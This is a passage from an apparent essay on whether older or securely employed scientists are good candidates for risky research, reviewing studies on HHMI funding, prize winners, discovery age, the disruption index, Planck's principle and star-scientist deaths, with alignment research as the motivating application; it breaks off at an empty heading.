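Tenure protects a professor's salary, but a laboratory scientist also needs grants. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, of the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and he shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for it. Capecchi later wrote that if he had failed to get strong data in time, his NIH funding would have come to "an abrupt end".

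Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biologists. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project, typically for three to five years, and a scientist who has little to show at the end is unlikely to get it renewed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appoints people and lets them change projects freely. Most first appointments in the study lasted five years. Investigators who lost their appointment got two more years of funding while they looked for other money.

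The institute does expect results eventually. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remainder at the second. Publications had no detectable effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second, when papers in the top 1 percent counted about twice as much as papers in general. This is close to the optimal contract for exploration in Manso's theory.

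Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended mainly on NIH funding. Both groups had earned their degrees around 1984 on average, so seniority can't explain differences between them. Azoulay's team removed people who had no good match in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners whose records had most resembled those of the Hughes investigators, and then compared how each group's output changed.

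Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers than they would have if they had followed the comparison group's path. They published 55 percent more papers in the top 5 percent by citations and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. We would expect more of both the best and the worst papers if they were taking more risk. The subject keywords on their papers also overlapped with those on their earlier work about 10 percent less than in the comparison group.

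The two groups' output was about the same for the first three years after appointment, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. An evaluation at three years would therefore have shown no benefit from the programme. A promise to forgive Lerner one bad year would cover far less time than the tolerance that seems to have worked here.

Other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Hughes investigators had much more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Adventurous students and postdocs may also have joined Hughes laboratories. The institute may be good at picking people who were about to do bold work anyway, although bold scientists can't simply apply, because universities nominate the candidates. Azoulay and colleagues had no rejected nominees to compare with, and they warn that the results may not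 extend to scientists with less exceptional records.

Even with those doubts, the Hughes study is better evidence about tolerance for failure than the tenure studies. Tenured economists had permanent salaries and produced fewer outstanding papers as the years went by. Hughes investigators had temporary appointments, generous funding and a demanding second review, and produced more. The two studies cover different fields and different people, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits Ederer and Manso's laboratory result on fixed wages.

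### What winners do after a major prize

A major prize gives researchers standing that a later failure is unlikely to take away. The Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, is a good test because it goes to people no older than about 40, many of whom already have permanent posts. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared medalists with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, but afterward the winners published less and spent time studying unfamiliar topics instead of writing papers.

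This is stronger evidence about changes of topic than the tenure study, because it compares winners with near-winners of similar ability. It doesn't show whether the new topics led to successful work. Winning the medal also brings several changes at once, including fame, invitations and the end of a competition that the winner may have been working towards for years.

Tripodi and colleagues cite similar findings for Nobel laureates, who often turn to less familiar topics after the award. Nobel laureates are usually much older than Fields medalists when they win, so the urge to explore after winning doesn't seem limited to one age. If mathematicians with permanent posts still change direction after winning, job security alone wasn't enough to make them explore. Many tenured professors may also hold back because they still have a reputation to build, even though their salaries are secure.

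## At what age do scientists do their most important work?

Many people who want the young to take the long shots believe great discoveries come early in life. Paul Dirac, who shared the 1933 Nobel Prize in Physics for work he did at about 26, wrote in a verse that a physicist past thirty is "better dead than living still". If great discoveries did generally come early, alignment would lose a lot by giving its long shots to Hanne Brandt, who is 56, no matter how secure her job is.

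### The ages of great discoverers

Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, collected the ages at which twentieth-century Nobel laureates and notable inventors did the work that made them famous. Only 7 percent did it by the age of 26, while 42 percent did it in their thirties, 30 percent in their forties and 14 percent after 50. The average age rose by about six years over the century. Jones found no such rise among baseball's most valuable players or world-record-breaking athletes, who don't have to learn more than their predecessors did before they can start.

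*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) looks more closely at 525 Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry and medicine. The table gives their average age when they did the prize-winning work.

| | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done before 1905 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| Work done after 1985 | 50.3 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Whole period | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

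The late figures could be off by a few years, but the rise is large in all three fields. Physics has the youngest winners over the whole period but the oldest since 1985, so its reputation as a young person's science comes from a few unusual decades. Around 1900, 60 percent of the winning physicists had done the work by age 40. The share peaked at 78 percent in 1934 and fell to 19 percent by 2000. Even so, a scientist's field and period together explain less than a fifth of the variation in age, so they are a poor guide to any one person.

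### Why physicists were so young in the 1920s

Werner Heisenberg was one of the young physicists building quantum mechanics in the 1920s. He made his first great contribution in 1925, at 23, two years after nearly failing his doctoral exams because he knew little about classical electromagnetism. Jones and Weinberg suspect that the new theory had made much of the older physics less necessary, so a 23-year-old had less to catch up on.

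To test this, they took the 100 most cited papers of each year in each field and measured the age of the references. Physics papers relied on recent work most heavily around 1935, close to the time when physics prizes most often went to work done young. Established physicists also began citing more recent work, so the shift didn't come only from young people entering the field.

Theory also seems to favour the young. Theorists were on average 4.4 years younger than experimentalists when they did their prize-winning work, and theory's share of winning work in physics peaked at 46 percent in 1933. But the mix of theory and experiment can't be the whole explanation, because the same rise and fall in young winners appears within each group. Jones and Weinberg found several trends that moved together, most strikingly in physics during the quantum revolution, but they say they have not identified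 causes.

In bacteriology, by contrast, middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of the major discoveries in the field's first 22 years, according to *An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields* (Wray, 2004). Wray elsewhere defines middle-aged as 36 to 45, and attributes this group's success to having more equipment, money and contacts. Those would matter a great deal in bacteriology, which needs a laboratory, and much less in quantum theory, which needed mainly mathematics. Two fields can't settle the question, but they show that young scientists don't always have an advantage in a new field.

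### How many scientists were there of each age?

Counting discoveries by age means little without knowing how many scientists there were of each age. Suppose that *p* is the share of scientists who are a certain age, and *x* is the average chance that a scientist of that age makes a great discovery. Then

share of discoveries made at that age = (*p* × *x*) ÷ (the sum of *p* × *x* over all ages)

A group can make many discoveries because each member is likely to make one or because the group is large.

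In Jones's data, about 56 percent of the discoveries came before the age of 40. In *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008) studied 6,388 professors in Quebec, 22 percent of whom were under 40. If 22 percent of the scientists who could have made Jones's discoveries were also under 40, those under 40 would have been 4.5 times as likely as older ones to make a great discovery. But that pool also includes doctoral students and postdocs. If counting them raised the share under 40 to 56 percent, younger scientists would have no advantage.

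Jones dealt with this by using American census data on the ages of the population, the workforce, and scientists and engineers. The results were nearly the same with all three. The age at which a scientist was most likely to make a great discovery rose from about 30 in 1900 to nearly 40 in 2000. The whole shift happened because great innovators began making important contributions later, at about 31 in 2000 compared with about 23 in 1900. Older scientists did not become more productive. People over 50 now make more discoveries because there are more of them.

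Scientists probably start later because they have more to learn first. Jones shows that a rise in the value of education would not make them study longer. Another year of study improves all later work but takes away a year of output. If education became twice as valuable, the gain would double, but so would the loss, because a year of work by someone already educated would also be worth twice as much. Longer study makes sense if researchers need more basic knowledge before they can contribute. Jones estimates that the later start has cut a great innovator's expected lifetime output by 30 percent.

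Comparisons between prizewinners and other scientists also need to use data from the same period. In *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*, Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues (2011) studied 96 people who won Nobel Prizes for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010. They had published the winning work at an average age of 41, with a range of 24 to 72. Matthews and colleagues point out that 78 percent of them were younger than 51, the average age of scientists leading NIH grants in 2008. But *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* puts the average wait for the medicine prize at about 16 years, so most of the 96 would have done their work between the mid-1960s and the mid-1990s. In 1980 the average leader of an NIH grant was 39, which makes the laureates look fairly typical for their time.

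Figures for grant leaders also leave out students and postdocs. Carol Greider was about 24 when she began publishing the work that won her a share of the 2009 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, and her doctoral adviser, Elizabeth Blackburn, held the grant that paid for it.

Even a perfect count of scientists at each age wouldn't show how many of them attempted long shots. Suppose that of every 1,000 scientists aged 35, 200 attempt one and 10 succeed, while of every 1,000 aged 55, 80 attempt one and 4 succeed. The younger group makes two and a half times as many discoveries, but each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success at either age. In that case, persuading Brandt to try would help alignment as much as persuading Dov Lerner, who is 28. If the older group had made 200 attempts for the same 4 successes, its success rate would be 2 percent, and Lerner would be the better choice. Prize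 records contain only successes, so we can't use them to distinguish these two cases.

### Can a scientist's best paper come at any time?

Studies of whole careers get closer to an answer because they include ordinary papers as well as famous ones. Eisenberg's *Study Shows Youth Isn't the Key to Making a Mark* describes a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues of 2,887 physicists, some working as early as 1893, and of scientists in other fields. Sinatra's team found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any paper they publish, from the first to the last. Researchers call this the random-impact rule.

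The rule still predicts that most people's best work will come early. Suppose somebody writes 50 papers, with 20 in the first decade of a career, 15 in the second, 10 in the third and 5 in the fourth. Each paper is equally likely to be the best, so the best one has a 40 percent chance of falling in the first decade and a 10 percent chance of falling in the last. On this account, young scientists make more breakthroughs because they publish more. Scientists differ in how well they turn ideas into highly cited papers, which Sinatra's team measured with a number called Q, but a person's Q stays roughly the same throughout a career.

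If the rule held for long shots, Brandt's age would not count against her next project, but a lack of time for research would, and the surveys of tenured professors suggest that many have little. Tenure looks like an exception to the rule, since hits made up a smaller share of professors' papers after tenure than before.

Among professors in the Quebec study who were still publishing, the number of papers in the most cited 10 percent kept rising with age until at least 70. The average impact of their papers fell until about 50 and then rose again, because professors in their forties and fifties published many ordinary papers alongside the good ones. As they aged, professors also moved towards the end of the author list, where the head of a team usually appears, so some of their late successes may owe a lot to the students and postdocs listed first.

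Another problem is that counting only people who still publish can hide a decline with age, because weaker researchers are more likely to have left. Suppose half of young researchers are strong and 12 percent of their papers are hits, while the other half are ordinary and 4 percent of theirs are. The average for the young is 8 percent. Twenty years later the ordinary ones have left, and the strong ones' hit rate has fallen to 8 percent. The average is still 8 percent, even though everyone who stayed got worse.

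Huifeng Yu and colleagues (2022) argue that something similar happens in biomedicine. According to Clancy's *Age and the Impact of Innovations*, they studied about 7 million papers published between 1980 and 2009, using the authors' career age. Gerald Marschke, one of Yu's co-authors, told SciTechDaily that older scientists have "stood the test of time" but on average "are not at their best anymore".

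This is hard to reconcile with random impact, because if each person's papers get worse on average, their best one should tend to come early. The two studies looked mainly at different sciences, though, so the conflict may reflect a difference between physics and biomedicine. For alignment, the safer reading is that an older researcher with a strong record is probably a better bet than an average young one, but may be a worse bet than the same person was at 35.

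### Disruption falls while novelty rises

Citation counts don't show whether a paper replaced older ideas or refined them, and some long shots aim to replace a whole approach. In *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (*Science*, May 2026), Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans tried to separate the two kinds of paper. They studied 12.5 million scientists who each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to Steimer's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (2026).

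They looked for two kinds of originality. A novel paper draws on areas of earlier work that other papers have not connected. A disruptive paper displaces the work it built on, so later authors cite the new paper instead. As scientists' careers went on, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. "Aging people are not less creative, they are just creative differently," Wu told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site.

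The rise in novelty with career age may also explain why American professors' work became more novel gradually, with no clear break at tenure.

The *Science* study also found that the average age of a scientist's references rises by about one month with each year of their career. The paper that scientists cite most often typically came out about two years before their own first publication. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier working paper by Cui, Wu and Evans, found that the average reference was eight years old at the start of a 40-year career and twelve at the end. The increase was faster for scientists whose most cited paper came in their first five years. Those who moved to new institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger co-authors cited newer work than those who did not. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that scientists who keep changing fields continue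 to innovate.

Gingras and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in Quebec, where professors' references became more recent until the age of 40 and then got older. Their study compared people of different ages over the same eight years, so it can't show how one person's references change over time. Both studies found older references among researchers later in their careers.

People who leave science could distort these results too. In Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa says it is hard to tell whether older scientists have become more conservative or the disruptive ones have left academia. That is a reasonable worry about the full sample, but it is less of a problem for another part of the study, which followed 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Their chance of producing a paper among the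 most disruptive 10 percent still fell sharply as they got older.

### How the disruption index works

The results depend on whether the disruption index measures what its name suggests. To score a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups. Let *i* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *k* the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The score is

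D = (*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*)

and it runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that Brandt publishes a paper with 30 references. Later, 7 papers cite hers but none of its references, 2 cite hers and at least one of its references, and 11 cite at least one of its references but not hers. Her score is (7 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.25. If one of her references had been a famous paper, so that 491 papers rather than 11 cited her references but not her paper, her score would be 5 ÷ 500 = 0.01, even though the citations to her own paper were the same. If she had cited only obscure work that nobody cited again, she would have scored 1.

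Larrègue and Gingras (2026) make several objections to the *Science* study in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. The first is that a paper needs very little influence to get a high score. If only three later papers cite it, two that don't cite its references and one that does, its score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. That is higher than Brandt's 0.25, but nobody would call such a paper a revolution in science.

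Their second objection comes from the study's own data on countries. The *Science* paper had argued that countries with young scientific workforces, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work. When Larrègue and Gingras labelled every country in the data, Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with 57.5 and 56 percent of their papers scoring positive. India came 26th with 34.3 percent, and China came 66th with 26.9 percent. Scientists in Iraq, Nigeria and China have average career ages between 5.2 and 5.5 years, so youth can't explain why Iraq's share is more than twice China's.

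Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of internationally known references with local ones. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged about 2,600 authors, compared with about 40,000 for the ten lowest.

This badly weakens the claims about countries, but it weakens the finding about careers less, because differences between countries can't produce a decline among the same 64,385 people as they get older. A change in how those people cite could, however. A scientist who cites more famous papers will get a larger *k* and a score closer to zero, whatever the new paper contains. The falling disruption scores and the attachment to old favourites may therefore partly measure the same thing.

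The third objection concerns retirement. Since 1994, American universities have not been able to make professors retire at 70. The *Science* paper compared the age of references in American and British papers up to 1999 and concluded that the change caused American scientists to cite older literature. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. Using the same data, they extended the comparison to cover 1974 to 2010. References grew older in both countries throughout, with no break in 1994, and the small gap between the countries opened around 1989, five years before the change.

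The effect could plausibly be delayed, since professors who stay on past 70 take time to build up in a department, but the gap should then have kept growing. In a second database, between 1995 and 2024, references averaged 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 years old in British ones. Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet none scores higher on disruption than the United States. They don't trust the disruption index themselves, so this comparison matters only to readers who do, but the evidence on references is enough to make the retirement claim look weak.

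### Do other measures show the same decline?

Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* study, has also worked on a replacement for the index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) sorts citations by the role the cited paper plays. A paper cited along with many later papers that build on it is serving as a foundation. A paper cited along with its own references is serving as an extension of earlier work. A paper cited with neither is probably serving as a ready-made component, such as a piece of software or a standard method.

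About 74 percent of the citations that the disruption index counts as disruptive were of the third kind. Someone who uses a software package and cites its manual has not abandoned the ideas behind it. The measure of foundations also identified Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index did. These results largely confirm the complaint that "disruption" is a misleading name for what the index measures.

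The fall in disruption scores over a career is therefore hard to interpret. Older scientists might overturn fewer ideas, or they might produce fewer of the tools and methods that people cite without also citing the work behind them.

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya studied age and new ideas without relying on citations. They searched more than 20 million biomedical papers for words and phrases and recorded when each one first appeared, to see who was working with new ideas. Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015) reports that scientists were much more likely to use new ideas in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers than later. But a new term may be a fashion, and a fashionable topic is often the safe choice for someone who needs a job, so the result tells us more about openness to new ideas than about long shots.

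Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) adds that senior researchers in the same study were more likely to publish on new topics when they were supervising a younger scientist. The records can't show whether the younger scientist suggested the topic or the senior one chose someone young to work on it.

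## Are older scientists slower to accept new ideas?

Joining a long shot means taking an idea seriously before most colleagues do. If scientists lose that ability as they get older, Hanne Brandt's secure job won't help much. The best-known statement of this worry comes from Max Planck, the physicist who started quantum theory. He wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* (1949) that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die and the people who replace them grew up with it. This claim is known as Planck's principle. Writers usually credit the shorter version, that science advances funeral by funeral, to the economist Paul Samuelson.

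Scientists had said similar things long before Planck, and a review of age and science on the blog Nintil collects several examples. Antoine Lavoisier, who explained the role of oxygen in burning, complained that the human mind "gets creased into a way of seeing things" and put his hopes in the young. Darwin did the same in *On the Origin of Species*.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought older scientists would be slower to give up an accepted theory because they had worked with it for longer. For the same reason, he expected new theories to come from people who are young or new to a field. Only the first claim, about acceptance, is Planck's principle. According to Wray's *Reflections on Method in Philosophy of Science*, Kuhn noted that both claims were widely held and needed systematic study.

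Planck's own life fits his principle badly. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on heat, but *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (Messeri, 1988) points out that physicists accepted it in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped to win the argument for him, was fourteen years older. Planck himself was an early supporter of Einstein, according to *Max Planck on innovation and age* (Fischer), but Klein (1966) reports that he could not accept Einstein's proposal that light consists of independent particles.

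### Who accepted evolution?

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested Planck's principle on British scientists' acceptance of evolution. They counted scientists as accepting it if they came to believe that species evolve, whether or not they accepted natural selection as the cause. Ten years after the *Origin*, 50 of the 67 scientists had accepted evolution. The accepters averaged 39.6 years of age and the holdouts 48.1, a difference in the direction Planck's principle predicts. However, ages varied a lot within both groups, and age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in acceptance. Among the scientists who accepted evolution, the younger ones did so no sooner than the older ones.

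A figure like Hull's, less than 10 percent, is compatible with a real difference between age groups. If 65 of every 100 younger scientists and 35 of every 100 older ones accepted an idea, age would explain only 9 percent of the variation, even though the younger group was nearly twice as likely to accept it. Such a figure does mean that age is a poor guide to whether any one scientist will accept an idea.

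Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995) looked at the same theory and the same decade. According to Fischer, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists and found that age had no influence. This strengthens the result on evolution but doesn't test it on a second theory.

Diamond, who had worked on the Darwin study, examined a case from his own time in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980). Cliometrics is the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. He classified 117 people as cliometricians or not, and found that year of birth had a statistically significant effect but again explained less than 10 percent of the variation. This is a weak effect for a case where one would expect age to matter, since an older historian would have to learn new techniques and would have fewer years to use them. Good test cases were also hard to find. Diamond had tried the same analysis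 on marginal utility theory in economics, but thought the result was of questionable value, partly because the people who later accepted the theory were between 4 and 34 years old when it appeared.

Gorham's *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991) tests the idea on a single physicist, James Jeans. Jeans at first defended the classical theory of radiation against the quantum theory, but by 1914, in his mid-thirties, he was writing a report defending the quantum theory. In *Report on Radiation and the Quantum-Theory* (1924), he recalled that most British physicists who knew anything of the theory had been suspicious of it, so the earlier report "had to be an apologia as well as an exposition". The evidence persuaded Jeans to change his mind, which Planck thought opponents of a new theory rarely did.

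Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, conclude that Planck's principle has received "little empirical support" when tested. They cite three studies (Hull et al., Gorham, and Levin et al.), two about evolution and one about the physicist James Jeans, so this conclusion rests on few cases. They also suggest that resistance may be hard to find in scientific revolutions, because the consequences of ignoring one are so serious that even stubborn scientists give in. Resistance might do more harm in ordinary research, which they study through the deaths of star scientists.

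### A larger sample of controversies

The best evidence for Planck's claim comes from *Openness to Scientific Innovation*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Genius* that pools data on almost four thousand scientists in 28 controversies from 1543 to the 1960s. According to Nintil's review, scientists younger than the sample average were 1.6 times as likely to support an innovation as older ones, and supporters were on average 14.6 years younger than opponents. Among the most committed people on each side, the age gap was almost twice as large.

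The effect of age varied widely between controversies. For Freud's psychoanalytic theories, the correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50, so age explained a quarter of the variation. In the nineteenth-century dispute over whether life can arise from non-living matter, the correlation was +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 43. People with liberal social attitudes also tended to support innovations, so positions in some of these disputes probably depended on morals and religion as well as evidence. That makes the result for Freud a poor guide to alignment, where ideas such as a mathematical guarantee for a power grid seem unlikely to offend older researchers more than younger ones. The chapter doesn't test whether the effect of age has changed over time.

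Another limitation of most of these tests is that they study ideas that succeeded. Long shots usually fail, so it would help to know who believes in ideas that turn out to be wrong. Diamond studied this in 1988 using polywater, a supposed new form of water that many chemists took seriously until it proved to be a mistake. Young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in it, which suggests that they aren't simply more open to anything new.

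### Who moves while an idea is still disreputable?

The averages above combine people who accepted an idea early, when doing so could damage a career, with people who accepted it once it was respectable. Messeri separated the two groups in a study of scientists' acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's outer shell consists of large moving plates that carry the continents.

The idea that continents move was a long shot for decades. Alfred Wegener's version, continental drift, met fierce opposition in the 1920s, especially in the United States. Geologists reopened the question in the 1950s after British studies of magnetism in rocks, and by 1966 there was strong evidence from the sea floor. The rock there carried stripes of alternating magnetism, as it should if new floor forms at underwater ridges while the earth's magnetic field repeatedly reverses. The essay on plate tectonics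 in Works in Progress describes the theory going from fringe to full acceptance in ten years, "with nary a funeral in sight".

Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists and found the year each began research based on moving continents. The few who had done so by 1963 had careers averaging nineteen years longer than the rest. For those who switched in 1964, the gap was twenty-three years. After the evidence of 1966, the gap narrowed and then reversed, with younger scientists more likely to switch. Older scientists therefore adopted the theory first, while it was still risky, which is the opposite of what Planck's principle predicts.

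McCann studied scientific papers from 1760 to 1795 and found that, over the whole period, younger authors were more likely to use Lavoisier's oxygen theory, as Lavoisier had hoped. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to him. Younger scientists became more likely to convert only after 1785, when the theory was already winning acceptance.

Messeri's explanation is that young scientists have more reason to adopt a new theory but more to lose if they are caught supporting a discredited one. An invented calculation with Brandt and Dov Lerner, the 28-year-old on a short grant, shows how this could produce a reversal. Suppose that adopting a new theory adds an average of 0.1 a year to a researcher's output until retirement. While most colleagues think the theory is nonsense, the harm from supporting it is 1 for Brandt, mostly in embarrassment, and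 6 for Lerner, because it might end his career.

| | Years left | Gain from adopting | Net gain while disreputable | Net gain once respectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner | 41 | 4.1 | −1.9 | 4.1 |
| Brandt | 13 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Brandt should adopt the theory early and Lerner should wait, because once the theory is respectable, he has about three times as much to gain as she does. Both behave sensibly, and neither is more open-minded than the other.

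This is the argument from security again, now with some historical evidence, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Messeri's sample included only a handful of early adopters, and he measured career length rather than job security. He did control for eminence and research interests.

Another explanation is that the older scientists accepted continental drift earlier because they remembered when it was still an open question. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes how American geologists largely closed the question in the 1930s, after two of them proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and let animals cross. A scientist with thirty years of experience in 1963 had started around 1933, when the debate was still fresh, while one with ten years of experience had probably learned as a student that it was over.

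Oreskes traces American resistance to continental drift to commitments that had little to do with age. Wegener's sweeping theory looked like bad science under American geologists' shared view of proper method, and it seemed to contradict their model of how mountains float. Europeans were more receptive. Supporters of drift were of all ages. Reginald Daly, its strongest American defender, was a Harvard professor in his fifties in the 1920s, while the British geologist Arthur Holmes was in his thirties. When the theory was revived, Harry Hess was in his fifties and Keith Runcorn in his thirties.

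### Accepting, working on and originating an idea

Accepting an idea is different from originating it or working on it. A scientist can accept an idea and change almost nothing about their work, as a Victorian naturalist could decide that species evolve and go on classifying beetles. Working on an idea while colleagues doubt it takes years and a salary for those years.

A long shot needs someone to come up with a doubtful idea and people who will work on it, but these can be different people. For example, ARC has already stated the claim that its agenda depends on, and a researcher who joins now would help find out whether it is true.

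The tests on evolution measure acceptance, so they are weak evidence about who would attempt a long shot. They do remove one reason for ruling out Brandt, since a scientist in her fifties is quite capable of changing her mind. Other findings that people often cite alongside Planck are about who comes up with new ideas. Wray found that middle-aged scientists were more likely than any other age group to have started the revolutions Kuhn discusses, at an average age of 38 by Fischer's account. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) presents the fall in disruption scores over a career as a sign that Planck may have been right. Those scores come from scientists' own papers, so they can't show whether older scientists reject other people's ideas.

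Packalen and Bhattacharya provide more direct evidence. They found that younger biomedical researchers use new ideas more often. Nintil puts the rate at about 22 percent for researchers just starting out and 15 percent for those forty years into a career. But many of those ideas were probably already fashionable, so this result fits Messeri's later period, when younger scientists adopt new ideas faster.

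Messeri's and McCann's early adopters are the most direct evidence left on who works on an idea while it is doubtful, and the young were not first in either case. In an interview with Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, a professor named Gates, who expects to be in the last decade of his career, describes his current work as "high risk" and doubts that he would be as confident about it without his secure posts. His remark fits the pattern, though a professor who had become more cautious would be less likely to say so.

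### Older scientists as an audience

Older scientists also affect long shots they don't attempt, by reviewing and criticising them. In a working paper, Cui and colleagues used software to classify 236 million citations by purpose, and counted those that contrast or compare two pieces of work as critical. Over thirty years of a career, the share of a scientist's papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent. Critics were also older than the scientists they criticised more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence of hostility, since comparing results is a normal part of research and a paper with more references has more chances to include a comparison.

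Cui's team also found that new topics appeared more slowly in fields with a larger share of scientists who had been publishing for twenty years or more. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, although the team could not establish that it was the cause. McCann found a similar pattern in the eighteenth century, when the average age of scientists was rising in Britain and falling in France. British scientists of every age were slower than the French to take up the oxygen theory. If that holds more widely, a scientist of any age with an unfamiliar idea would do better in a young field than in an old one.

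## What happens to a field after a star scientist dies?

Leading scientists who reject a new idea do limited harm if everyone else is free to work on it. Planck's remark suggests a worse problem, that a field may have to wait for its leaders to die before it can advance. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay and colleagues tested this in the life sciences by looking at what other researchers do after a leader dies. Deaths suit this test better than retirements because a scientist may retire or change topic when a field goes stale, whereas a death usually has nothing to do with how the research is going.

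### Subfields that lost their star

The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists, who had earned large grants, high citation counts, many patents, a place in a national academy or a major award. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age was 61, and they had published an average of 138 papers.

One of the 452 stars was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003. In his last five years he published 12 papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. For each paper, the researchers used a search tool in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to find the articles closest to it in content. They found 72 for a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, and that group counts as one subfield. The stars had 3,076 such subfields in total.

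The search tool compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, not citations or collaborations. Defining the subfield by citations to Herskowitz would have left out researchers who studied the same problem without using his work, and those researchers turned out to matter a great deal.

Azoulay's team also needed subfields that had not lost a star. For the yeast paper, they looked in the same journal and year for papers led by living stars of similar age, with similar numbers of authors and citations. One match was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, who had earned his PhD within a year of Herskowitz. The articles related to Perelson's paper became a control subfield, and the team treated it as if its star had also died in 2003. There were 31,142 control subfields, and before the deaths they followed similar paths to the subfields that lost a star.

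The controls are essential because these subfields usually shrink over the same period even when no star dies. The team built each one around a paper from the star's last few years, and activity peaks around that time and then fades. Suppose that scientists who never worked with the star publish 10 papers a year in each of two subfields. Later they publish 7.6 a year in the one that lost its star and 7 in the control. Both have declined, but the first has 7.6 ÷ 7 = 1.086 times as many papers as it would have had if the star had lived, an increase of 8.6 percent.

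### Who published less and who published more

That is the increase the study found. The table gives the changes relative to the control subfields, leaving out the star's own papers.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's past co-authors | Down 20.7% |
| By everyone else | Up 8.6% |
| All | Up 5.2% (could be chance) |

Past co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so a modest rise in everyone else's output slightly outweighs a large fall in theirs.

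The loss among co-authors is the less certain of the two main figures. When Azoulay and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2015, they estimated that loss at about 40 percent and the gain among everyone else at about 8 percent. The gain also depends on the method. In the online appendix, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin report a gain of about 5 percent when each subfield has only one control, which could be due to chance, and 28 percent when they combine all of a star's subfields into one.

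The extra papers were often important. The next table covers papers by people who had never worked with the star, sorted by citation rank among all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Citation rank | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | Down 3% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | Up 1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | Up 3% (could be chance) |
| Top 25% to top 5% | Up 13% |
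| Top 5% to top 1% | Up 26% |
| Top 1% | Up 38% |

By the time the star died, researchers outside the star's circle had published an average of only about 1.3 top-1-percent papers per subfield, so a 38 percent increase means a few extra papers for every ten subfields.

The rise in highly cited papers is also more trustworthy than the rise in total papers. When a star died after a long illness, non-collaborators published about 14 percent more papers, but when the death was sudden the increase was under 3 percent and could have been chance. Sudden deaths are a better test, because stars who know they are dying can arrange for close colleagues to take over. In the top 1 percent of papers by citations, however, the increase was between 36 and 40 percent in both cases.

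If the newcomers had been taking more risk, the number of poorly cited papers should have risen too. It didn't, which suggests better work more than greater risk-taking. But failed projects may never have been published, so the study can't show how many newcomers attempted long shots.

The content of the new papers supports the same conclusion. They dealt with the subfield's central questions, but the growth came from papers that cited nothing else in the subfield, and it was about twice as large among papers that didn't cite the star as among those that did. The new papers also drew on more recent work. The increase was largest among papers with middling scores on the disruption index, and there was no increase among the most disruptive 5 percent. Azoulay's team describes many small revolutions that introduce new ideas without displacing the old ones.

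### Newcomers of what age?

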